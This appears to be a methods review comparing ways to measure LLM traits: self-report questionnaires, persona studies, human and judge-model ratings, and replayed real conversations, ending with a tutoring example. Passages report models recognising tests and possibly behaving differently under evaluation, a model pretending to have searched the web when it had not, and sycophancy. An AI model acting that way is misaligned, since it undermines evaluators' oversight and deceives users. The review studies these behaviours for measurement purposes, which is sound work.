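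Questionnaires don't always agree with one another, however. The base version of Llama 2 70B, without instruction training, had an average matching correlation of .00, and the chat version had .82. The chat model evidently responded to similar statements on the two questionnaires in similar ways, but both scores are still self-reports.

### Twenty-five models, their raters and their judges

Contreras compared methods that have much less in common, using 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None had a persona. To avoid questionnaire items that don't apply to a chatbot, Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing requests, adding disclaimers and giving in to users.

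Of these items, 240 were statements that the model rated from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis of the 240 statements found five groups, which together kept 100 of them:

- Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference is staying within the request and withholding judgment.
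- Guardedness is caution with requests that might be risky.
- Boldness is being original and opinionated.
- Verbosity is adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

These traits overlap little with the Big Five. The largest of the 25 correlations with scores on the Big Five Inventory was .53, between boldness and extraversion, and none of them was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

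For the behavioral sample, each model answered 20 ordinary requests five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. In one request, a user plans to boil an expensive ribeye steak for 20 minutes, and in another, a user asks when the Roman Empire fell. On Prolific, 151 people rated 300 of the responses using one statement per trait, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness. Three judge models rated all 2,500 responses using the same statements, but no judge rated a model from its own developer.

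The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column corrects the first for random error.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
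| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, but the models' self-reports hardly agreed with either. The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings had a 95 percent interval of −.07 to .18. Among humans, self-ratings correlate with a single observer's ratings at about .29 to .41, according to figures from Connelly and Ones.

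### Correcting for unreliability

Part of the low agreement could come from noisy ratings. Researchers can estimate the correlation without random error by rearranging the earlier formula for unreliable measures:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}},$$

where $r$ is the observed correlation and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. For verbosity, the observed correlation is .40. Self-reports from two halves of the runs correlated at .994, and the reliability of people's ratings was .31, so

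$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{.40}{\sqrt{.994 \times .31}} = \frac{.40}{.555} = .72.$$

Contreras reports .71, calculated from unrounded values. After the same correction, the correlations for the other four traits are still only between −.18 and .26, so noisy ratings can't explain why self-report failed on those traits. Correcting only for the noise in people's ratings raises the average correlation between their ratings and the judges' from .51 to about .77.

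Correcting a correlation doesn't make it more precise. The interval for verbosity's .40 runs from −.18 to .70, and dividing both ends by .555 gives −.32 to 1.26. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the upper end mainly reflects how imprecise an estimate from 25 models is. The interval should be wider still, because the .31 used in the correction is itself an estimate. Confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

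Self-report failed most clearly for guardedness. People's ratings were most reliable for this trait and agreed best with the judges' ratings, so the models evidently differed in how much they held back. Yet ranking the models by self-report gave, if anything, a slightly wrong order. Only four of the 20 requests called for caution, which may be part of the reason. On those four, which included a request for a realistic thriller scene about getting a fake driver's license, the correlation with self-report was .35. With only a handful of ratings per model, that could easily be chance (interval −.05 to .62).

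### When judges agree with the model but people don't

On responsiveness, self-report correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings and .18 with people's, although people and judge models agreed with each other at .59. A developer who validated the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that it works. A test of the difference between .53 and .18 gives $p = .042$, but it does not correct for the other four traits.

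If all three methods measured one thing, how low could the .18 be? Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the correlations of self-report, judges' ratings and people's ratings with a single common factor, none of them negative. If the three have nothing else in common, self-report and people correlate at $ac$, self-report and judges at $ab$, and people and judges at $bc$. The product of the last two is

$$(ab)(bc) = b^2\,ac \le ac,$$

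because $b^2$ can't exceed 1. The correlation between self-report and people should therefore be at least $.53 \times .59 = .31$, or .32 with unrounded values. The observed .18 is .14 below this minimum, which suggests that self-report and the judges share something that people don't respond to. But the interval for this difference runs from −.36 to +.07. Because it includes zero, 25 models aren't enough to rule out a single common factor.

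The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67 after Contreras controlled for word count, formatting and exclamation marks, so length and cheerful formatting probably aren't inflating the agreement. It could still be inflated if subject models and judges have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, since that would affect both how a model describes itself and how a judge rates replies.

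### Checks that need no raters

Self-reports agreed no better with countable features of the 2,500 responses. Self-reported verbosity correlated .12 with word count, .26 with the number of disclaimers, and .35 with offers of further help, though the interval for the last correlation barely excludes zero (.01 to .64). Self-reported responsiveness was unrelated to the use of headings, lists and bold text (.09).

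The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87 and people's at .44, but people's ratings were also much noisier. Correcting for that noise raises people's correlation to $.44/\sqrt{.31} = .79$, so people may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do, although Contreras concludes that judges rely on it much more.

This also casts doubt on the corrected correlation of .71 between self-reported verbosity and people's impressions of it. Those impressions correlate with length at .79, so if they mostly reflect length, self-report should correlate with length at around $.71 \times .79 = .56$. The observed correlation is only .12. Either self-reported verbosity reflects some other quality that people notice, such as unnecessary offers of help, or the .71 is too high.

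A count of refusal phrases failed validation as a measure of guardedness, because people rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, with a correlation of −.42. The models rarely refused requests outright, and the count included phrases such as "consult a doctor", which a model can add to a complete answer.

### What the self-report scales may have measured

Even two forms of self-report disagreed. The 60 scenarios covered the same twelve kinds of behavior as the statements, and the models chose the response they would be most likely to give. Across the 25 models, scores from statements and scenarios correlated at −.07 on average. Unreliable scores may explain part of this, because each kind of behavior had only five scenarios. But a model's standing on a behavior such as refusing requests evidently depended on how the researcher asked about it.

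The statements also have a scoring problem that could explain much of the gap. Within each of the five scales, all the items kept after the factor analysis count in the same direction. Disagreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness items raises the score, even though some of them contradict each other. For example, one item is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification," and another is that the model follows instructions exactly as stated. A model that rejects both is scored as more responsive, although at least one of them should describe it.

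A general tendency to agree or disagree with statements therefore affects every score. Models that disagree often will score high on responsiveness and deference and low on the other three traits. Some of the correlations between the scales fit this pattern. Responsiveness correlated with boldness (−.63) and deference (.43), and deference correlated with guardedness (−.64), but the other seven correlations were weak. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate the scales' internal consistency, but reports a gap of at most 0.22 points between items originally written in opposite directions.

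Questionnaire items also varied in how closely they matched the rating statements. One verbosity item, that the model gives more context than the user asked for, is almost the same as the statement raters judged. Of the 16 guardedness items, only six are about refusing or treating requests as risky, while others describe an impersonal style or concern for accuracy. Verbosity may have been the exception partly because its questionnaire and rating form covered the same thing.

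Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of self-report in language models, because the items were written for models and so the use of human traits can't explain it. The evidence against using these 100 items to predict behavior is strong, but the evidence against questionnaires in general is weaker, since better-balanced items might do better. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) supports the conclusion with tests of human traits, reporting that questionnaire scores don't consistently predict what models do in other tasks.

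### Personas that agree with themselves

Another 2026 study found much higher agreement between methods. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, studied models instructed to play a particular person, which developers use in place of human users when they train and test assistants. They scored each persona on six facets of the Big Five: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. They used three methods:

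- In the self-report, the persona rated 18 statements five times in different orders, and the median was its score.
- In the scenario test, it chose among responses to 30 situations, and each response had a fixed score from 1 to 5.
- In the open-ended questions, it recounted concrete behavior in 18 written answers, which a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored three times each.

No humans rated the answers. The open-ended questions are also more like an interview than a behavioral sample, because the persona only describes its behavior.

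The main dataset had 75 personas, 40 fictional characters and 35 public figures, from the Personality Database, the fan-voting website that also supplied the labels for InCharacter. Each prompt contained either the persona's name with a trait profile, the name alone, encyclopedia text, quotations, or a description based on the quotations. Another 200 personas came from WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of chatbot conversations. For these, the model received a user's conversation, or a profile that GPT-5.5 had extracted from it, and had to answer as that user.

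GLM-5.1, Hy3-preview, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b played the personas. Each combination of model and prompt type had its own matrix of correlations across personas. The table shows the average correlations between measures of the same facet and the share of tests that met all three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria above.

| Source of personas | All pairs of methods | Self-report and scenarios | Self-report and open-ended answers | Met all three criteria |
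|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality Database | .73 | .80 | .71 | 68% |
| WildChat | .69 | .79 | .67 | 75% |
| LMSYS | .61 | .69 | .59 | 63% |

On the main dataset, 99 percent of the 360 tests met the first criterion, 79 percent the second and 71 percent the third. The failures were concentrated in certain facets. Every test of respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three criteria, but only 18 percent of the tests of creative imagination met the third. The three methods evidently did not separate creative imagination well from other facets, such as intellectual curiosity, which belongs to the same broad trait.

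The methods agreed more on the order of the personas than on how high each one scored. On the main dataset, self-report and open-ended answers correlated at .71, but a stricter coefficient that also penalizes differences in the level and spread of scores was .59. On LMSYS, the figures were .59 and .42.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the criteria would not be met so often if an answering style raised or lowered all six facets together. That seems right, but a shared prompt can also produce results that meet the criteria, because the matrix can't detect a shared cause that affects each trait separately. If a prompt describes someone as polite and lazy, all three methods will probably agree on both traits, whether or not any of them measures a lasting trait. The same problem could arise with the personas that wrote social media updates.

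The methods can also agree with one another when the persona differs from the character it is meant to match. When the prompt stated the traits, self-reports correlated with the fans' votes at .95. When the prompt used quotations or a description based on them, the correlation fell to between .30 and .41 (the paper gives both figures). With plain quotations, self-reports and scenario choices still correlated at .68 for fictional characters and .81 for real people. The quotations apparently led a model to portray much the same character on both measures, whether or not fans saw the character that way.

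### Why the two studies disagree

Self-report statements and scenario choices are the most useful methods to compare, because both studies used them and neither study needed raters to score them. The two methods correlated at .80 across personas from the Personality Database and at −.07 across Contreras's default models. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this difference.

Human raters aren't the main reason, because they had no part in either of those two correlations. Where human raters were used, replacing them with judge models raised the average correlation with self-report only from .09 to .13. The choice of rater may still matter for some traits, such as responsiveness.

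Personas may differ more from one another than default models do, and a wider range of trait levels raises correlations. Suppose two equally accurate methods correlate at .73 across personas, so that the trait accounts for 73 percent of the variance in each score. If default models differed only half as much, as measured by the standard deviation, the trait variance would fall to a quarter, and the correlation would be

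$$\frac{.73/4}{.73/4 + .27} = .40.$$

The standard deviation would have to fall to about a fifth of its size to bring the correlation down to .09. The default models' self-reports were not that similar, with responsiveness scores ranging from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the scores hardly changed between runs. People's ratings varied too little to be very reliable, but correcting for unreliability raises the average correlation with self-report only to about .15. A narrow range and random error are therefore not enough to explain the low correlation.

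A narrow range could matter more when models also have stable answering habits. If the models' real differences in a trait are small, but some models consistently agree with statements more than others do, self-report scores will mostly reflect that habit. The correction can't remove the habit's effect, because a habit that repeats in every run looks like reliable measurement.

Because of the same habits, it matters whether a study compares personas or models. Suppose models A and B behave identically, but A rates every statement one point higher. If a study compares personas that are all played by A, each persona's score rises by the same point, which doesn't change the correlation with another method. But a study that compares A with B will find a difference that no rater or scenario confirms. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because they kept the model fixed within each matrix,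 whereas Contreras had to compare models.

The persona prompt is the other likely reason, and prompts that were more explicit about traits did produce more agreement. Zhang and colleagues also correlated each persona's six facet scores from the self-report with those from the other methods. The average correlation was .92 when the prompt included a trait profile, .85 with only the name and .74 with plain quotations. Part of each figure comes from what most personas have in common, since the correlation rises when nearly all of them score high on some facets and low on others. In 15 percent of cases, a persona's scenario scores matched its own self-report more closely than they matched any of the other 74 self-reports. That is far above the 1.3 percent expected by chance, but it also shows that many personas had similar profiles.

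However, a persona prompt doesn't guarantee agreement. Every chatbot in the studies by Zou and colleagues and by Huang and Hadfi had a persona, but self-reports often matched people's ratings poorly. In both studies, people rated conversations about something other than the persona's traits. Agreement is probably highest when every method has the persona talk about itself or choose how it would act. That can't explain the −.07, though, because statements and scenarios are both forms of self-report.

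The main causes are therefore unlikely to be human raters or a narrow range combined with random error. The data can't separate the effect of using a persona prompt from the effect of comparing personas instead of models, because one study did both and the other did neither. The two studies also used different traits and items, and Contreras's one-directional scales would be especially sensitive to answering habits.

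An experiment could separate the two by testing 25 models with the same fifty personas and without a persona, using the same balanced items and human ratings of ordinary replies. The researcher could then correlate self-report with the ratings across personas within each model and across models within each persona. If self-report matched the ratings across personas but not across models playing the same persona, a shared prompt would not be enough to produce agreement between models. A developer could also train copies of one model to different levels of a trait and test them without a persona prompt. If self-report and ratings still ranked the copies similarly, their agreement could not come from a description in the prompt.

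## Which method best captures what a model does in use

Two methods can agree because the same prompt or the same answering habit shaped both scores, so agreement alone can't show which one to trust. A better test is what each method predicts. The target is what a deployed model tends to do over the conversations it actually has. If $D$ stands for those conversations and $b_m(c)$ for how patiently model $m$ behaves in conversation $c$, its patience in use is the average

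$$B_m = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[\,b_m(c)\,].$$

The value depends on both $D$ and the model. The same model may give patient replies in a travel app and curt ones in a coding tool.

The test of a method is whether its scores predict behavior that wasn't used to produce them. For example, a researcher could rate how patient several models are in their replies to fifty users in March, then check whether the higher-rated models were also more patient with other users in April. Questionnaires can be tested the same way, so the test doesn't favor observer ratings.

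*The Personality Illusion* tested whether questionnaire scores predict behavior. Twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation. They then completed tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking in a card game, bias in linking names to good or bad words, two aspects of honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy, meaning whether a model gave up its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. About 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A higher agreeableness score therefore did not reliably predict whether a model would be more or less sycophantic.

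### Questions about one specific behavior

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's intention to do it. That intention depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they perceive and their sense of control. In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about .47. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the new questions asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a specific card game.

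Eleven models answered a questionnaire and did four tasks, on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each model ran under 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and wording of the questionnaire. The researchers correlated each model's answers with its behavior across these conditions. The models did the tasks either in the same conversation, after the questionnaire, or in a new conversation with no record of the answers.

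The table shows the average correlations. The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one version matched its behavior in the other.

| Task | Question about | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behavior in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

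Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at .40 on average over the first three tasks, close to the human figure. The best Big Five traits correlated at only .06 to .07 on those tasks. Three of the 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behavior were significant, fewer than chance alone should produce, and only one of them had the expected sign.

In separate conversations, the link between questionnaire answers and behavior held up well for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly stable (.59), but their behavior changed when the questionnaire wasn't in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that asking a model to evaluate a way of acting pushes it toward acting that way. If so, the .47 partly measures the effect of the questions. Users don't normally give an assistant a questionnaire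 before asking for help, so separate conversations better reflect how a model behaves in use.

In both versions, stronger intentions to avoid implicit bias went with more implicit bias. A stable inverse correlation can still predict behavior, but only if one knows that it is inverse. The correlation may also result from how the behavior was scored. Each questionnaire had two opposed wordings, and the analysis adjusted the sign of the behavior score to fit the wording. Suppose a model shows a bias of .5 in every run, and the adjustment turns this into −.5 for one wording. If the model also endorses one wording more than the other, its answers and adjusted scores will correlate strongly even though its behavior never changed.

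Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's link fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent from one conversation to the next but didn't restore the link for any model that had lost it.

These results partly support the use of self-report. Some of the earlier failures came from asking about broad traits, and a question about a specific behavior can provide information that a Big Five item doesn't. For honesty, the correlation held even in a new conversation. But all these correlations compare runs of one model, so they don't show that the model that rates itself most honest is the most honest of the eleven. When Contreras compared models, items about specific chatbot behaviors still barely matched people's ratings. So far there is little evidence that specific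 questions can rank default assistants.

### When ratings predict only other ratings

The case for rated behavioral samples depends on a model's behavior in some conversations predicting its behavior in similar ones. That seems likely, since the same network produces both, but much of the evidence for it is circular. Contreras, for example, found that self-report didn't match the ratings and recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on rated samples. Because the comparison used the ratings as the standard, it could test only the accuracy of self-report.

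Repeating the ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. If they all like cheerful prose, they will overrate a cheerful model's patience as much in April as in March.

To check that trait ratings reflect more than the raters' taste, researchers can test whether the ratings predict something other than another rating, on tasks the raters haven't seen. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) separates observers' trait ratings from direct records of what someone did, and argues that nearly all research on language models has used self-reports or ratings. For a chatbot, the record could show how often it corrected an outdated price or followed the refund rules. A rater's taste can't affect whether the price in a finished budget is right, but such outcomes still need checking, since Contreras's count of refusal phrases turned out not to measure caution.

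### Values in 308,210 real conversations

The second premise is that the sample covers the conversations a model has in use. A researcher who writes twenty prompts will probably miss most of them. Developers can avoid this by sampling their own conversation records, as *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) did at Anthropic. That study coded values, but the same procedure could also code personality traits.

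"Values in the Wild" started with a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. A model removed those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant showed in each conversation, through its choices as well as its statements. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9 percent, while others were tied to particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

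To protect privacy, nobody read the sampled conversations. Instead, six annotators checked the procedure on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and found that the extracted values fit in 98.8 percent of cases. The annotators saw the model's answer and judged whether it was reasonable, which is a weaker check than coding the conversations independently and comparing the results. The researchers also didn't measure how well the annotators agreed, and people who send feedback may have unusual conversations.

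Huang and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. Claude judged Claude's responses and may be biased toward finding helpfulness in them. The procedure can also count values expressed in text a user requested as the assistant's own. For example, a requested prayer may be labeled "religious devotion". A personality study would face the same problem with an angry speech written for a play.

Coding each model's own traffic is also a weak way to compare models, because different people use them for different things. In the same study's separate samples, 62.1 percent of conversations with Claude 3 Opus passed the filter for subjective topics, compared with 43.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Opus had seemed warmer, the difference in topics could have been the reason.

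### Giving a new model old conversations

Researchers can remove that difference by giving every model the same real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method at OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grader model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations.

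Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing how well a method predicts behavior in use. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others in every model, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the prediction worked about as well overall. The replayed conversations were more useful when rates changed. Across releases, they correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

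The replay underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, and have since changed the setup.

The study is still partly circular because the same grader scored both the predictions and the outcomes. If the grader mistook a certain phrase for deception, it would make the same error both times. A replay also tests only one reply at a time. It can start late in a long coding session, but the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the replay can't show whether the new model would have become curt on its own.

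Outside researchers can instead replay public conversations, which doesn't require a developer's help. Predictions from 100,000 WildChat conversations, most of them with models from 2023 and 2024, were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat replays identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between similar assistants.

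### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-chosen sample fails to show what a model does in use if the model acts differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from standard tests of coding, mathematics and alignment, and mistook only 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution" often made the tests recognizable. Personality studies may be harder to recognize, since a request for a birthday poem has fewer such signs, but researchers would have to check.

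A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, most plausibly on traits with an approved answer, such as honesty or patience. Replaying real conversations reduces this risk. GPT-5.2 flagged replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to its rate for real use than to its rate for standard tests.

Researchers can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in safety tests and in real traffic, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to change only the features that make a request look like a test, for instance by removing the exam format from half the requests, and see whether the trait scores change.

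It also matters why a model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A homework problem that looks like a test will look like one in real use too, so the model's behavior in the study is still representative. But a fake folder that no real user would have is a problem, because it raises suspicion only in the study.

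### Judges that reward style

The last premise is that the scores reflect the model's behavior rather than the polish of its replies. A judge model asked for a general impression of patience can easily give higher scores to replies that are longer or kinder in tone. Asking the judge whether specific behaviors occurred makes this less likely.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used both kinds of question when Claude Sonnet 4 rated 10,022 conversations. Research assistants checked 160 of them. On yes-or-no questions about which considerations a conversation contained, the model agreed with a person 79.0 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 72.9 percent of the time. The model's agreement rate may be higher only because its answers resemble those of an average person, without one individual's mistakes. The percentages include chance agreement, but they suggest that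 a judge model can replace a second human coder for such questions.

People still have to establish that the questions measure the right thing. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), researchers validated eight rating items with human judges before having models apply them to 838 conversations, without telling the models that the speaker was an AI.

### The methods compared

No study has tested all the methods in the same way on the same models, so the table combines results from different studies. Its validity column gives the most relevant evidence for default assistants where there is any. The costs are approximate. Contreras paid raters $2.50 for a session of about six ratings, or about 40 cents per rating.

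| Method | What it observes | Cost | Known validity | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire | The model's description of itself | Very low | Correlated .09 with people's ratings across 25 models (Contreras) | Training can shape self-description separately from conduct |
| Questions about one behavior | Stated intentions and attitudes | Very low | .40 within a conversation, mostly lost outside it (Kocielnik and colleagues) | The questions can change the behavior |
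| Interview | Claims in the model's own words | Low | Fits fans' views of fictional characters; untested against conduct | A good judge can't correct a false claim |
| Scenario test | A choice among given responses | Low | Unrelated to questionnaire statements across 25 models; untested against conduct | The item points out the problem that the model would have to notice |
| Word counts | Countable features of text | Very low | Weak links to traits in people; few tests on models | Ignores context and the quality of advice |
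| Human ratings | Replies or transcripts | High | Correlated .51 with judge models across 25 models | Too few raters, and samples that are too narrow |
| Judge-model ratings | Replies or transcripts | Low | The same .51 with people | All judges may reward the same style |
| Users' ratings | The user's own conversation | High | Direct for impressions; untested against later conduct | A pleasant tone can hide careless work |
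| Coded replays of real conversations | New replies in real contexts | Low per reply, but requires records | Predicted misbehavior rates after release (Williams and colleagues); untested for traits | The setup differs from the product, and graders make errors |

Coded replays probably best capture what a model does in use, because they start from real conversations and a developer has checked their predictions against real use. However, that evidence concerns misbehavior, and a trait such as warmth is harder to define than a false claim about a web search. Users' ratings remain the obvious choice for measuring warmth as users experience it. When no real conversations are available, ratings of replies to invented prompts are the next best option, provided that the prompts are varied and people check the judge's ratings.

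### Whether a tutoring model is patient

Suppose a school has to choose between two tutoring models and cares most about patience. It first has to say what a patient tutor does. When a student still doesn't understand after two explanations, a patient tutor tries a different one, without criticizing the student or simply giving the answer.

Both models would probably give the patient answer on a questionnaire or a scenario test. The school may also want students' ratings, which would show which tutor feels patient. But a student can't easily tell a new explanation from an old one in friendlier words.

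The school already uses an older tutoring model, so it can replay real sessions, with permission and with the names removed:

1. Staff search the records for messages in which a student asks about the same point for the third time. If these make up 2 percent of all messages, a random sample of 300 would contain only about six, so it is better to look for them directly.
2. They cut off 300 conversations at that message and have both models write the next reply.
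3. Two teachers, who don't know which model wrote which reply, record whether it contains a new explanation, addresses the student's actual mistake, reproaches the student or gives away the answer.

The teachers should first code about fifty replies separately and compare the results. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators did this for 48 conversations. Their agreement, corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha), was .72 on whether the model's answer had become worse, but .46 on whether the user had given a cue that invited agreement. If the teachers reach only .46 on "addresses the actual mistake", they need a clearer definition before they code the rest. A judge model could then take over the coding if it matches the teachers on replies they have already coded.

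Suppose A gives a new explanation in 85 percent of its replies and B in 60 percent. With 300 replies each, the margins of error are about 4 and 6 percentage points, so the difference is real for this kind of message. But the teachers also rate overall patience from 1 to 5, and they give B 4.7 and A only 4.1. B starts with "Great question, let's go through it together!" and then repeats the previous explanation almost word for word. By the school's definition, A is the more patient tutor, and B's higher overall rating mostly reflects its tone.

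Test recognition is less of a concern than usual when the model is a tutor. GPT-5.2 mistook some real requests for tests, including schoolwork, which a tutor will see every day. The measurement should therefore include any effect that suspecting a test has on the tutor's behavior.

The replays can't show how A behaves after an hour of its own explanations. The school should randomly assign classes to A or B for a few weeks and count the new explanations each model gives after a third request. Before starting, it should write down its prediction that A will give more of them. If B gives as many as A in real lessons, the replays have failed the test for this trait, and the school should choose based on the lessons.
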